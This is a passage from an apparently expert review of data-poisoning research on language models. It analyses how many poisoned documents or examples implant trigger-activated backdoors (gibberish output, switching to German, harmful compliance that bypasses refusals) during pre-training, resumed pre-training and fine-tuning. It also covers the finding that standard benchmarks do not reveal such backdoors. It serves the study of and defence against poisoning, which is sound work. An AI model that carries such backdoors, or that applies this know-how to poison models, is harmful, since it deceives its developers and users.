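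$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of tokens, and the two $P$s are the models' perplexities on clean text. The constants $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and over the course of training, but the damage always grew with the share. So the finding about counts concerns hidden, triggered behaviour. Someone who wanted to make a model worse at everything would get very little from 250 documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens.

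### Why the curves overlap when plotted against poison seen

Because the poisoned documents are scattered evenly, a model that is 40% of the way through training has trained on about 40% of them, whatever its size. (The number varies slightly by chance, and halfway through a run with 250 documents it will usually be within 16 of 125.) At 40%, the 13-billion-parameter model has trained on 104 billion tokens and the 600-million-parameter model on fewer than 5 billion, but both have trained on about 100 of the 250 documents. This is why curves for different sizes can rise together when the horizontal axis shows progress through training.

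Runs with different numbers of poisoned documents mostly line up when plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen so far. They don't line up when plotted against training progress, because a model with 500 documents reaches any given number in half the time a model with 250 takes. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the trigger starts to have an effect after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in both the 250-document and the 500-document runs.

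This overlap is itself a test of dilution. When the largest model has seen 125 poisoned documents, it has trained on 130 billion tokens if the corpus contains 250 of them, but only 65 billion if it contains 500. If clean text steadily undid the effect of the poison, the model should need clearly more poisoned documents to learn the backdoor in the run with 250.

The match is close but not perfect, and it is worst for the smallest model. Judging by when the effect first appears in training, the 600-million-parameter model needed about 190 documents in the sparser run and about 100 to 125 in the denser one. Clean text may have weakened the poison here, but the learning rate is another possible cause. The model meets its 125th poisoned document halfway through training in the sparser run, compared with a quarter of the way through in the denser run, and by then the learning rate has probably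 fallen further.

Anthropic's charts are also inconsistent with each other in places. For the 2-billion-parameter model trained on the optimal amount of data, one chart shows the increase in perplexity reaching over 500, while another shows perplexity itself settling at about 200 to 320. For the smallest model, the second set of charts shows the trigger briefly producing a perplexity of 200 to 350 near the start of training. This early bump, which is absent from the first set, may occur simply because a barely trained model continues any unfamiliar string badly. These differences are a reason not to read much into the height of the curves, but the two sets are reasonably consistent on when the lasting rise begins, which is what matters for the count.

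### Separating model size from the amount of data

In the main runs, every increase in clean text came with an increase in model size. The number of poisoned documents needed could therefore have stayed nearly constant because larger models learn faster, which offsets the dilution by clean text. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say their results agree with Bowen and colleagues' finding on model size if clean data dampens the poison's effect at least slightly.

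It helps to write the two effects down. Suppose the number of poisoned documents that an attacker needs is

$$K = c\,\frac{D^{a}}{N^{b}}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ measures dilution: it is 0 if clean text makes no difference and 1 if the attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus. The exponent $b$ measures how much more a larger model learns from each document. In the main runs $D$ is always $20N$, so $K$ is proportional to $N^{a-b}$. A constant count therefore shows only that $a$ and $b$ are about equal. Both could be zero, but both could also be one half.

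The runs on half and twice the optimal data hold $N$ fixed, so they measure $a$ alone. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 6 to 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on 20 to 80 billion. The backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smaller model and about 100 to 200 in the larger one, with no visible shift across the half, optimal and double corpus sizes in either model.

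For the smaller model, the dilution exponent $a$ is well below one half, because the runs with 500 and with 250 poisoned documents both worked on the doubled corpus. If a fixed share were necessary, four times as much data would have required four times as many documents, or 600 to 1,000, and even the 500-document runs would have failed. If $a$ were one half, the model would have needed 300 to 500, and the 250-document runs would have ended before it saw enough of them.

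The same runs also contain a direct reversal, where the higher poison rate failed and the lower one succeeded:

| 600-million-parameter model | Poison count | Poison rate (tokens) | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion training tokens | 100 | 0.0028% | no |
| 24 billion training tokens | 250 | 0.0018% | yes |

The model size is the same in both rows, so greater sample efficiency cannot explain the difference. The 2-billion-parameter model shows the same reversal at lower rates. These same-size comparisons are the study's best evidence that the count matters more than the rate, even though the headline comparison between the smallest and largest models covers a much wider range of rates.

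A mild dilution effect could still have gone unnoticed. With $a$ at 0.2, quadrupling the data raises the required count by about 32%, which would be hard to see in curves that differ this much between seeds. The experiment also covered a narrow range of data compared with current practice. The doubled runs reached 40 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on nearly 850. Olmo 3's corpus was about 42 times as large as that of the 7-billion-parameter model in this experiment, so 250 poisoned documents would average only about one per 24 billion tokens.

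If $a$ is 0.2 and still applies at that distance, the attacker would need about twice as many documents, or roughly 530. If $a$ were 1, the number would be about 10,600. Most of the worrying conclusion therefore holds even with a modest amount of dilution. But the value of $a$ comes from models with at most 2 billion parameters, and nobody trained a small model on the 260 billion tokens that the largest model received, which would be the most informative comparison.

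For the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the only comparison at a fixed size is between 250 and 500 documents. That comparison varies the clean text per poisoned document by a factor of two, but it also changes when the model sees the poison during training. It remains possible that, from 2 billion to 13 billion parameters, larger size makes poisoning easier and more clean data makes it harder by nearly the same amount. This would not matter to an attacker targeting a Chinchilla-optimal model. It would matter when estimating the risk to a small model trained on trillions of tokens, because dilution would increase without a larger model to offset it.

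### A threshold between 100 and 250

The researchers tested only three counts, so the experiment shows only that the minimum for this backdoor and documents of this length is above 100 and at most 250. The number 250 became well known because it was the smallest count tested that worked, but 180 might also have worked for some model sizes.

In the curves for the two largest models, the effect began after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the minimum may be only slightly above 100. That doesn't mean 125 would be enough. A backdoor that appears partway through training has time to grow stronger, but with only 125 poisoned documents in the corpus, the model would see the last of them near the end of training, when the learning rate is probably low.

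Three seeds are also too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. If an attack works in all three runs, its true success rate could still be as low as about 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. Pooling all the sizes gives 24 runs with 250 documents. Anthropic describes the attack as reliable, which suggests that all 24 succeeded. If so, the average success rate across these settings is probably at least 88%.

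It is also unclear whether the number of documents is what matters. All the poisoned documents had similar lengths, so going from 100 to 250 also increased the number of poisoned tokens and the number of gradient steps that included poison. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make the page bigger. That would work if the number of tokens is what matters, but the 72 runs did not test it. A single page of 420,000 tokens would be split to fit the model's input window, and most of the pieces might not contain the trigger unless the attacker repeated it.

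### Larger models, harder behaviours and later training

The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow. In the from-scratch runs, they planted only one simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Earlier work had already found that backdoors in code, or ones that bypass safety training, are harder to achieve. They also did not put these models through realistic post-training. The paper therefore does not claim to show a complete attack, in which someone plants text on the web and the finished assistant later misbehaves.

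The same paper's experiments with resumed pre-training and fine-tuning also suggest that the number of poisoned examples is what matters, and they test other behaviours. However, they cannot show whether the from-scratch result holds for larger models.

No independent group appears to have repeated the from-scratch runs, and no revision seems to have added more counts or larger models. A year later, Hu and colleagues still cited the study as a preprint. The independent checks so far have used fine-tuning, and their results are mixed. *SilentCall* (2026) supports, in 161 runs, the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, while *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that the amount of clean data changes the effect.

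Pre-training poison can also have a gradual effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, whose training data included planted discussions that favoured one thing over another, with no trigger. A clean 65-million-parameter model preferred the favoured option 55.3% of the time. Poisoning 0.001% of tokens raised this by 3.0 percentage points, 0.01% by 9.5 and 0.1% by 18.6. An attacker who wants to shift a preference may therefore have no threshold to reach, and more poison would simply produce a larger shift. Those runs fixed the share of poisoned tokens, so they do not show how the shift would change if the number of poisoned examples stayed the same and the corpus grew.

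The work closest to a follow-up with a harder behaviour is by Hu and colleagues, two of whom, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, also worked on the October 2025 study. Besides their main experiments on a fixed corpus, they trained a few models on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of data, with as few as 250 poisoned documents, to try to make an agent issue the attacker's command. With 250 documents, the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters never issued it, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

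Hu and colleagues' result does not contradict the gibberish result. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens, less than an eighth of the dose in the October 2025 study. They did one run per setting and measured these models only after post-training, which may have removed the backdoor. Their result still shows that 250 documents are not always enough to poison a language model, since even 2,500 had almost no effect on the two smaller models.

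A few of these runs also allow a rough test of whether a fixed number of poisoned documents has the same effect across model sizes for this harder behaviour. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the command appeared for 0.6% of prompts in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model. But when Hu and colleagues trained the largest model three times at a higher dose, changing only the seed, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. With that much variation between seeds, one run per size is not enough to tell whether the effect changes with model size.

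## October 2025: poisoning a model part-way through pre-training

The 72 from-scratch runs tested only one crude behaviour, with the poison spread thinly throughout training. They could not show whether a subtler backdoor follows the same rule, or whether it matters when the poison appears and how tightly it is clustered. Training new models to find out would have taken dozens more full runs, so Souly and colleagues instead resumed the pre-training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from several points and added poison there.

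### Restarting a run from a saved state

Pythia's original training run took 143,000 gradient steps, each on a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That is about 2.1 million tokens per step and 300 billion in total, or 43 tokens per parameter, roughly twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Its makers published intermediate checkpoints and the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that converts gradients into weight updates.

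An optimiser has a state because it uses more than the current gradient. Adam, the standard choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight. If $g_t$ is the weight's gradient at step $t$, these are

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

and, leaving aside a correction for the first steps of a run, the weight moves by

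$$\Delta\theta_t = -\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are constants a little below one, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first average smooths the direction of movement. Dividing by the square root of the second average keeps the steps similar in size whether a weight's gradients are usually large or small.

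Someone who has only the weights must start both averages from zero. The next steps then differ from those in the original run, and the averages take a while to recover. This would have distorted the results of the shortest of the Pythia tests, which lasted ten steps. With the optimizer state restored, the model learns from a poisoned batch much as it would have at the same point in the original run. The researchers also kept the original settings, including the batch size, but used a fixed learning rate in some tests.

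Resuming training from a checkpoint saves a lot of compute, since even 300 steps are only about 0.2% of Pythia's training. But a resumed run reproduces only the steps it covers, and a backdoor that appears within 300 steps might still fade over the next 50,000.

### Switching from English to German

The planted behaviour was language switching. Each poisoned sequence began in English and switched to German for about 300 tokens after the trigger. The English text came from a held-back part of the Pile, so it resembled the model's ordinary training data.

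Souly and colleagues argue that most backdoors in earlier pre-training work, including those that produce gibberish, only make the model's output collapse. Making the model switch languages is closer to the targeted change a serious attacker would want. It also makes scoring fair, because a more capable model doesn't score higher for that reason alone.

Still, this targeted behaviour is fairly easy to teach. A model trained on the Pile has probably already learned some German, so the poison only has to connect that ability to the trigger. If an attacker wanted the model to do something it had never learned, the poison would have to teach the ability as well.

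### Mixtures of poisoned and clean batches

The first set of tests started at step 71,000, almost exactly half-way through the run, and continued for 100 steps. The researchers varied the poison density, so that 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in a poisoned batch carried the backdoor. They also varied how often a poisoned batch came up: at every step, every second step or every fifth step, with clean batches in between. The nine combinations give very different totals over 100 steps:

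| Poison density | Poisoned batch every step | Every 2 steps | Every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 102 sequences) | 10,240 sequences (10% of all) | 5,120 (5%) | 2,048 (2%) |
| 25% (256 sequences) | 25,600 (25%) | 12,800 (12.5%) | 5,120 (5%) |
| 50% (512 sequences) | 51,200 (50%) | 25,600 (25%) | 10,240 (10%) |

At a fixed density, the spacing of poisoned batches made no visible difference to how many poisoned examples the model needed. At a density of 10%, for example, the model reached a given ASR after about the same number of poisoned sequences whether every batch contained some or only every fifth did. In the second case, it had trained on more than five times as much clean text by then.

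A separate comparison used 300-step runs with overall poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Because the runs were the same length, those with lower rates also had fewer poisoned examples by the end. The researchers could separate the effect of the rate from that of the number by measuring the ASR at checkpoints during each run. A run at 5% has trained on about 300 poisoned sequences after six steps, while a run at 0.1% takes all 300 steps to reach that number and by then has trained on about 50 times as much clean text. When Souly and colleagues plotted the ASR against the number of poisoned examples so far, the points from different rates overlapped. The equation they fitted to the Pythia results has no term for the amount of clean data.

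According to the paper, varying density and frequency gives poisoning rates of 0.1% to 5%, but the nine combinations above give rates of 2% to 50% of sequences. Counting only the German tokens as poison would give about 0.3% to 7.3%, which doesn't match either. The 300-step comparison probably included sparser mixtures than the paper lists, or its rates use a different denominator, so it's uncertain which rates the experiment covered. This matters less for the finding about counts, because a plot against the number of poisoned examples doesn't use the rate.

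This experiment supports the from-scratch result by showing that the count also predicts success better than the rate for a second behaviour and in a model from a different family. It provides little evidence about whether a model forgets poison over long gaps, because the longest gap in the nine mixtures was four clean batches, or about 8 million tokens. In the largest from-scratch model with 250 poisoned documents, the average gap was about a billion tokens. If clean text weakens a backdoor slowly, the effect would hardly be visible after four batches, so the from-scratch runs remain the better evidence on forgetting.

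### Why denser batches needed more poison

At higher densities, the model needed to see more poisoned examples to reach the same ASR. Some pairs in the table isolate this effect. For example, a density of 10% at every step and a density of 50% at every fifth step both give 10,240 poisoned sequences in 100 steps, with the same amount of clean text, but the first spreads them over 100 gradient steps and the second over 20. The denser mixture was less effective per example, so poisoned examples were not interchangeable.

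With denser poisoned batches, the model learned the backdoor in slightly fewer steps but needed more poisoned examples. As a hypothetical illustration, if raising the density from 10% to 50% had cut the number of poisoned batches needed from 20 to 16, the number of poisoned examples would have risen from about 2,000 to about 8,200. Within this range of densities, the number of poisoned steps therefore seems to have been more nearly constant than the number of poisoned examples. This is an awkward qualification to the paper's main claim, that the number of poisoned examples determines whether an attack succeeds.

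Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model may need a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, but have left this for others to test. Putting more poisoned examples in each batch uses up examples without adding steps. "Sequential" cannot mean consecutive here, since poisoning every fifth batch was as effective per example as poisoning every batch.

The arithmetic of a gradient step makes this plausible. If a share $d$ of the batch is poisoned, the gradient for the whole batch is

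$$G = (1-d)\,\bar g_{\text{clean}} + d\,\bar g_{\text{poison}}$$

where each $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the examples of that kind. Raising $d$ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the poison's contribution five times as large. But all 512 poisoned examples are judging the same weights, and since they all teach the same thing, their gradients largely repeat one another. Only after the weights have moved can the next batch correct what is still wrong. Five batches with 102 poisoned examples each allow five such corrections, whereas one batch with 512 allows only one. Adam also limits the benefit of a larger gradient, because it divides by the typical size of recent gradients.

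A simple formula helps to keep the possibilities apart. Let $n$ be the number of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch, and suppose that the number of poisoned steps needed falls as $n^{-p}$. The number of poisoned examples needed, $K$, is the number of steps times $n$, so

$$K \propto n^{\,1-p}$$

If $p$ is 1, only the count of poisoned examples matters. If $p$ is 0, only the number of steps matters, and the count needed rises in proportion to the density. In the Pythia runs between 10% and 50% density, $p$ looks closer to 0 than to 1. But $p$ probably varies with density, because a single poisoned example in a batch of 1,024 is outnumbered by 1,023 clean ones, and adding a second might well double the effect.

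Some evidence for this competition comes from fine-tuning. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to summarize computer code and planted a backdoor that replaced the summary with a fixed sentence. With 10 poisoned examples among 10,000, the average ASR was over 80% at a batch size of one and under 5% at a batch size of 32. Their explanation is that larger batches give the backdoor fewer updates and mix more clean data into each one.

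The first half of that explanation can't account for much here. With only 10 poisoned examples in about 313 batches, two of them rarely land in the same batch, so the number of poisoned steps per pass through the data stays very close to 10. But each of those steps now also includes 31 clean examples. The result therefore suggests that the strength of the poison within each step matters, as well as the number of poisoned steps. Part of the drop may also come from the larger batch size, which means fewer updates altogether. One of the three models barely learned to summarise code at batch size 32, scoring 2.7 on a standard measure of summary quality, compared with 18.3 when the researchers trained it on clean data at their default settings.

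The density effect hardly arises for an attacker who posts documents on the web. If someone scattered 250 poisoned documents at random over Pythia's 143,000 batches, the chance that at least two shared a batch would be only about one in five. Nearly every poisoned document would be the only one in its batch, so the number of poisoned gradient steps would be almost the same as the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues similarly say they don't expect realistic attacks to put many poisoned examples in one batch.

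### Poisoning after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches

Another test varied how much clean text the model had seen before the first poisoned example. The researchers took the checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps and trained each on ten batches containing only poisoned sequences, whereas the mixtures had clean text between the poisoned examples. They ran the test three times per checkpoint with different random seeds.

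The researchers trained all three checkpoints at the same learning rate, the very low one that the original run had reached at step 142,000. If each checkpoint had used its own rate, the later ones would have taken smaller steps, which could be mistaken for greater resistance to poison.

| Starting checkpoint | Clean tokens seen before | Fully poisoned batches for a strong ASR | Batches needed if the share decided |
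|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 73 billion | about 4 | 4 |
| 71,000 | 149 billion | about 4 | about 8 |
| 142,000 | 298 billion | about 4 | about 16 |

The last column shows how much poison the other checkpoints would have needed to match the first checkpoint's share of all data seen so far. For the last checkpoint, this is more than the ten batches it got. So the amount of poison needed is clearly not a fixed share of the data over this fourfold range of clean data.

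The test could have missed a weaker effect of earlier clean training, because each batch adds 1,024 poisoned sequences at once. A model that needs 3,200 poisoned examples and one that needs 4,000 would both have the backdoor after the fourth batch but not after the third. The test also put all of the poison after all of the clean text. It therefore shows that a model with a long clean history is no harder to poison, but not whether clean text that comes later weakens the poison. Further training on clean data did slowly weaken the backdoor.

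The researchers repeated the test with the learning rate that the original run had used at each checkpoint. The models again reached a high ASR after roughly the same number of poisoned batches, but the results were noisier at step 35,000, where the learning rate was higher. Repeating the test this way makes the finding somewhat more useful in practice, since a model in a real run would train on the poison at whatever learning rate the schedule had reached. But models learn the backdoor so quickly from fully poisoned batches that a moderate effect of the learning rate could be hard to see.

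Those four batches did not lower clean accuracy, but they did lower near-trigger accuracy somewhat, meaning that the model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. This might be expected, since the batches contained no clean sequences. The English text before each trigger gave the model examples of when not to switch, but nothing taught it to ignore similar phrases. In fine-tuning experiments, *Homeopathic Learning* similarly found that clean examples without the trigger can help a model tie the behaviour to the trigger. When Pythia went back to clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to nearly 100%. Souly and colleagues conclude that an attacker gains something from poisoning earlier, because the later clean training makes the backdoor harder to detect.

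Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning either. The researchers trained the last checkpoint on five poisoned batches and then on 995 clean ones, which completed the original 143,000 steps. On eight standard tests of language and reasoning, the resulting model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

### Comparing 250 documents with 4,096 sequences

Four batches of 1,024 sequences are 4,096 poisoned examples, about 16 times as many as the 250 documents that were enough in the from-scratch models. It would be easy to conclude that a half-trained model is harder to poison than a new one, or that German is harder to teach than gibberish. The two figures support neither conclusion, because nearly everything about the experiments differed:

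| | Training from scratch | Resumed Pythia, checkpoint test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | four sizes, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | one, 6.9 billion parameters |
| Behaviour | gibberish | switching from English to German |
| Poisoned text | documents of about 1,680 tokens | sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 300 of them German |
| Placement | scattered at random over the whole run | batches of nothing but poison, in a row |
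| Learning rate | the full schedule | fixed at a very low value |
| Test of success | rise in perplexity above 50 | share of responses that switch language |
| Dose that worked | 250 documents, while 100 failed | about 4,096 sequences |

The placement alone could explain the gap. If the same Pythia model received one poisoned sequence per batch instead of 1,024, the formula above implies that it would need about $4 \times 1{,}024^{\,p}$ poisoned sequences. That would be 4 if only the number of steps mattered, 128 if $p$ were one half, and 4,096 if only the count mattered. These figures are not reliable forecasts, least of all the first, but they show how little we can infer about a sparse attack from the 4,096 sequences used here. The researchers used full batches to test whether earlier clean training makes a difference, and for that purpose the number of poisoned sequences hardly matters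 as long as it is the same for all three checkpoints.

Percentages would be even more misleading. Five poisoned batches out of 143,000 are 0.0035% of Pythia's training data. The 250 poisoned documents also happened to be 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model trained from scratch, but the five Pythia batches contained 20 times as many poisoned examples.

The weak influence of clean data does carry over from one setting to the other. In the from-scratch runs, a model of a given size needed about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on half or twice the optimal amount of data. The Pythia model needed about the same number of poisoned batches after four times as much clean training, and spacing the batches out made no clear difference either. These tests have different weaknesses, so it is unlikely that unrelated flaws produced the same pattern in all of them.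 Resuming from a checkpoint therefore looks like a reasonable way to learn which factors matter in pre-training, but there is no comparable reason to trust it for the number of documents an attacker would need.

### What a matched experiment would hold fixed

No study published by late 2026, including those on continued pre-training for specialised fields, appears to compare how many poisoned examples it takes to change a model in training from scratch and in continued pre-training under matched conditions.

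In *Layer of Truth*, the nearest study, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pre-training of four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 well-known facts. Some passages gave the true answer and others a plausible false one. When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer to 21% to 28% of questions. When half were false, most of the models did so over 60% of the time, and when 90% or more were false, the models did so 79% to 91% of the time. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

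This experiment doesn't help much in estimating how many poisoned examples are needed, because it used no trigger, its lowest poison rate was 10%, and it included no models trained from scratch for comparison. A rough estimate is possible from one run, which lasted at least 11,610 steps of four passages each, or nearly 900 passages per fact. If the passages were evenly divided among the facts, a 10% rate would mean about 90 false passages per fact. That is fewer than the percentage might suggest, but in an ordinary corpus, 90 false passages about the capital of France would compete with a great many accurate ones.

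Among the from-scratch studies, *Gaperon* (2025) is closer to the Pythia tests in its choice of behaviour. It describes a family of English and French models with language-switching triggers in their pre-training data. The triggers still worked at a high rate after training on trillions of tokens. That is far more clean text than Pythia was trained on, so language switching can clearly be planted from scratch. But the models were meant for research on detecting and removing backdoors, and we can't tell from a working backdoor how small a dose would have been enough. Hu and colleagues also poisoned agents trained from scratch, but nobody seems to have tested the behaviour they planted by poisoning a resumed training run.

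A matched experiment would compare two training runs that use the same model size, clean corpus and set of poisoned documents. In the first, the researchers would scatter a given number of the documents over the whole run. In the second, they would train on clean text for nine-tenths of the run, restore the weights and optimiser state, and scatter the same documents over the final tenth. Both runs would use the same total number of tokens, and the researchers would test both models in the same way. Repeating this with, say, 50, 100, 250 and 500 documents would show the threshold for each kind of run.

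The two groups of runs would still differ in poison density and learning rate unless the researchers controlled for both. Squeezing the documents into a tenth of the run raises the density. In a 12-billion-token run with batches as large as Pythia's, the final tenth has only about 570 batches, and 250 randomly placed documents would land in about 200 of them. Placing one document per batch in both groups of runs would keep the number of poisoned steps equal. The learning rate would be lower in the final tenth. Churina and colleagues found that their models learned much less in one pass through the data at a very low rate than at a high one, so the effect of a lower rate could easily be mistaken for an effect of the stage of training. A third group of runs, with the poison confined to an early tenth and a test straight afterwards, would help to separate the two.

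The amount of computing needed can't be the main obstacle. With a 600-million-parameter model, four poison counts and three seeds, the two halves would take about as much computing as 16 complete runs of that model. That is less than 4% of what a single 13-billion-parameter run took in the from-scratch study.

Even this experiment would only test a faithful continuation of the original run, and many developers continue pre-training differently. They often take a finished open model, for which only the weights are available, and train it on a much smaller collection of medical, legal or other specialised text. The optimiser starts afresh and the learning rate rises again from near zero, as it did in the Qwen runs. A fixed number of poisoned documents would also make up a larger share of such a collection, so more of them would fall into the same batch. The Pythia results suggest that the model's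 long earlier training on clean data would offer little protection, but they don't show how many poisoned documents an attacker would need in this setting.

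## October 2025: counts in fine-tuning, and what raises or lowers them

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pre-training, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more. Souly and colleagues varied it a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, whereas their from-scratch runs varied it only fourfold for any one model size. Tens of poisoned examples were usually enough, regardless of the amount of clean data. The learning rate and the position of the poisoned examples in the run mattered much more.

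### Harmful compliance in Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that its developer had already trained to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers wanted it to go on refusing unless the request ended with the trigger. They built each training set from three kinds of example:

- harmless requests with ordinary answers, which made up most of the larger datasets
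- harmful requests without the trigger, followed by a refusal
- harmful requests with the trigger, followed by a harmful answer

Only the third kind is poison. Each dataset had equal numbers of the second and third kinds, so one with 50 poisoned examples also had 50 refusals. The researchers used only harmful questions that the model had refused before fine-tuning, so any compliance afterwards must have come from the training. They trained for one pass over the data, with a batch size of 32 and a constant learning rate of 0.00005, and ran each setting five times.

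The ASR rose steeply with the number of poisoned examples and changed little with the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues summarise the Llama results with a fitted equation, which had an average error of 0.7 percentage points:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $b$ the number of poisoned ones. It gives these values:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 training examples | 10,000 | 100,000 |
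|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

With 30 or more poisoned examples, using a hundred times as much data barely changes the attack success rate (ASR). With 10, it cuts the ASR by more than half, so clean data seems to offer some protection against an attacker with far fewer poisoned examples than the threshold. The equation can't give an ASR above 86%, but at least one model, trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests.

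The same model had a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. It scored 75% on an easy set of science questions. The original Llama scored 95%, and a model fine-tuned without any poison scored only 50%. Souly and colleagues think that part of the drop came from the answer format, because the training data had no multiple-choice questions. The poisoned model refused 39% of requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 6% for the original and 29% for the model fine-tuned without poison. Each of these tests had only 100 questions. A developer would probably notice that fine-tuning had damaged the model, but the damage would give no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

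Clean data had the same weak effect when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model. The service may use LoRA, a different learning rate or a different schedule, and the model may also be a different size.

Across the hundredfold range, the researchers increased only the number of harmless examples. They kept the number of refusals, the clean examples most closely related to the backdoor, equal to the number of poisoned examples. A company's safety data might contain thousands of refusals for every poisoned example, and these experiments did not test how that would affect the number of poisoned examples needed.

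### Language switching with 50 to 90 examples

The researchers also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after the trigger, as they had with Pythia. They drew clean data from 125,000 English questions and answers, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo itself to write the German answers for the poisoned examples, so that the German stayed close to what the model would write anyway.

The researchers tested datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weakest for the largest dataset, because cost limited the researchers to one run for most poison counts and two runs each for 40, 50 and 60. The two smaller datasets had two or three runs per count.

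Each batch contained a single example, so every poisoned example had its own gradient step. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples spread over 100,000 steps, the model took an average of about 1,100 to 2,000 clean steps between poisoned ones. The longest gap in the resumed Pythia runs was four clean batches. The German experiment is therefore a better test of whether a model forgets the poison between exposures, at least when the gap is measured in gradient steps. Any forgetting was too weak to change the count much.

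Because the behaviour is the same, these runs allow a more direct comparison between fine-tuning and continued pre-training:

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning | Pythia, resumed pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples per poisoned batch | 1 | 1,024 |
| Poisoned gradient steps needed | 50 to 90 | about 4 |
| Poisoned examples needed | 50 to 90 | about 4,096 |

Pythia needed 45 to 82 times as many poisoned examples as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 12 to 23 times as many poisoned steps. Fine-tuning therefore looks far easier to poison when measured by examples, but far harder when measured by steps. Differences in batch size could explain much of this discrepancy. If both results lay on one curve, the number of poisoned steps needed would fall roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of poisoned examples in each batch. Doubling that number would then cut the steps needed by about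 a quarter, whereas a proportional effect would halve them. But the models, learning rates and text formats also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training stage.

### Working through the fitted equations

To find their equations, Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many possible formulas for a simple one that fits the data. For language switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the result was

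$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\,b}}$$

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the ASR is $2/n$, or 0.2% for a dataset of 1,000. Each poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9. As the exponent approaches zero, the ASR approaches 100%.

To find the number of poisoned examples for a given ASR, take logarithms twice and solve for $b$:

$$b = \frac{\ln\!\big(\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/\text{ASR})\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

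For an ASR of 80%, $\ln(1/\text{ASR})$ is 0.223. With 1,000 training examples, $\ln(n/2)$ is 6.21, so the ratio inside the outer logarithm is 27.9 and the required count $b$ is about 32. With 100,000 examples, $\ln(n/2)$ is 10.82, the ratio is 48.5 and $b$ is about 37. A hundred times as much data raises the required count by only five. If the attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, the count would rise from 32 to about 3,200.

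Both figures are well below the 50 to 90 that the researchers measured. The mismatch is hard to reconcile with the equation's stated average error of 0.8 percentage points. With 40 poisoned examples, for instance, the equation gives 91% for the smallest dataset and 85% for the largest, but no dataset had reliably passed 80% at that count.

Rounding is a likely explanation. The paper gives the base of the exponent only as 0.9, which could be rounded from anything between 0.85 and 0.95. Those two values give counts of about 20 and 65 for 1,000 examples. A base of 0.94 would give 54 for the smallest dataset and 63 for the largest, both within the measured range.

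The relative growth doesn't depend on the rounding, because the base cancels when one count is divided by the other. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the count by about 17%. For the Llama equation, the increase is about 11%, from 30 to 34. The equations therefore show how weakly the count depends on the amount of clean data, but they aren't useful for predicting the count itself.

Even the weak dependence may partly reflect how the researchers chose the equations. They required the formula to include the dataset size, the poison count and the ASR, so the presence of $n$ alone is not evidence that clean data matters. They also warn that small changes to the data, or to the mathematical operations the program can use, could produce a different formula.

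The Pythia equation has no $n$ despite that requirement:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\,b}}$$

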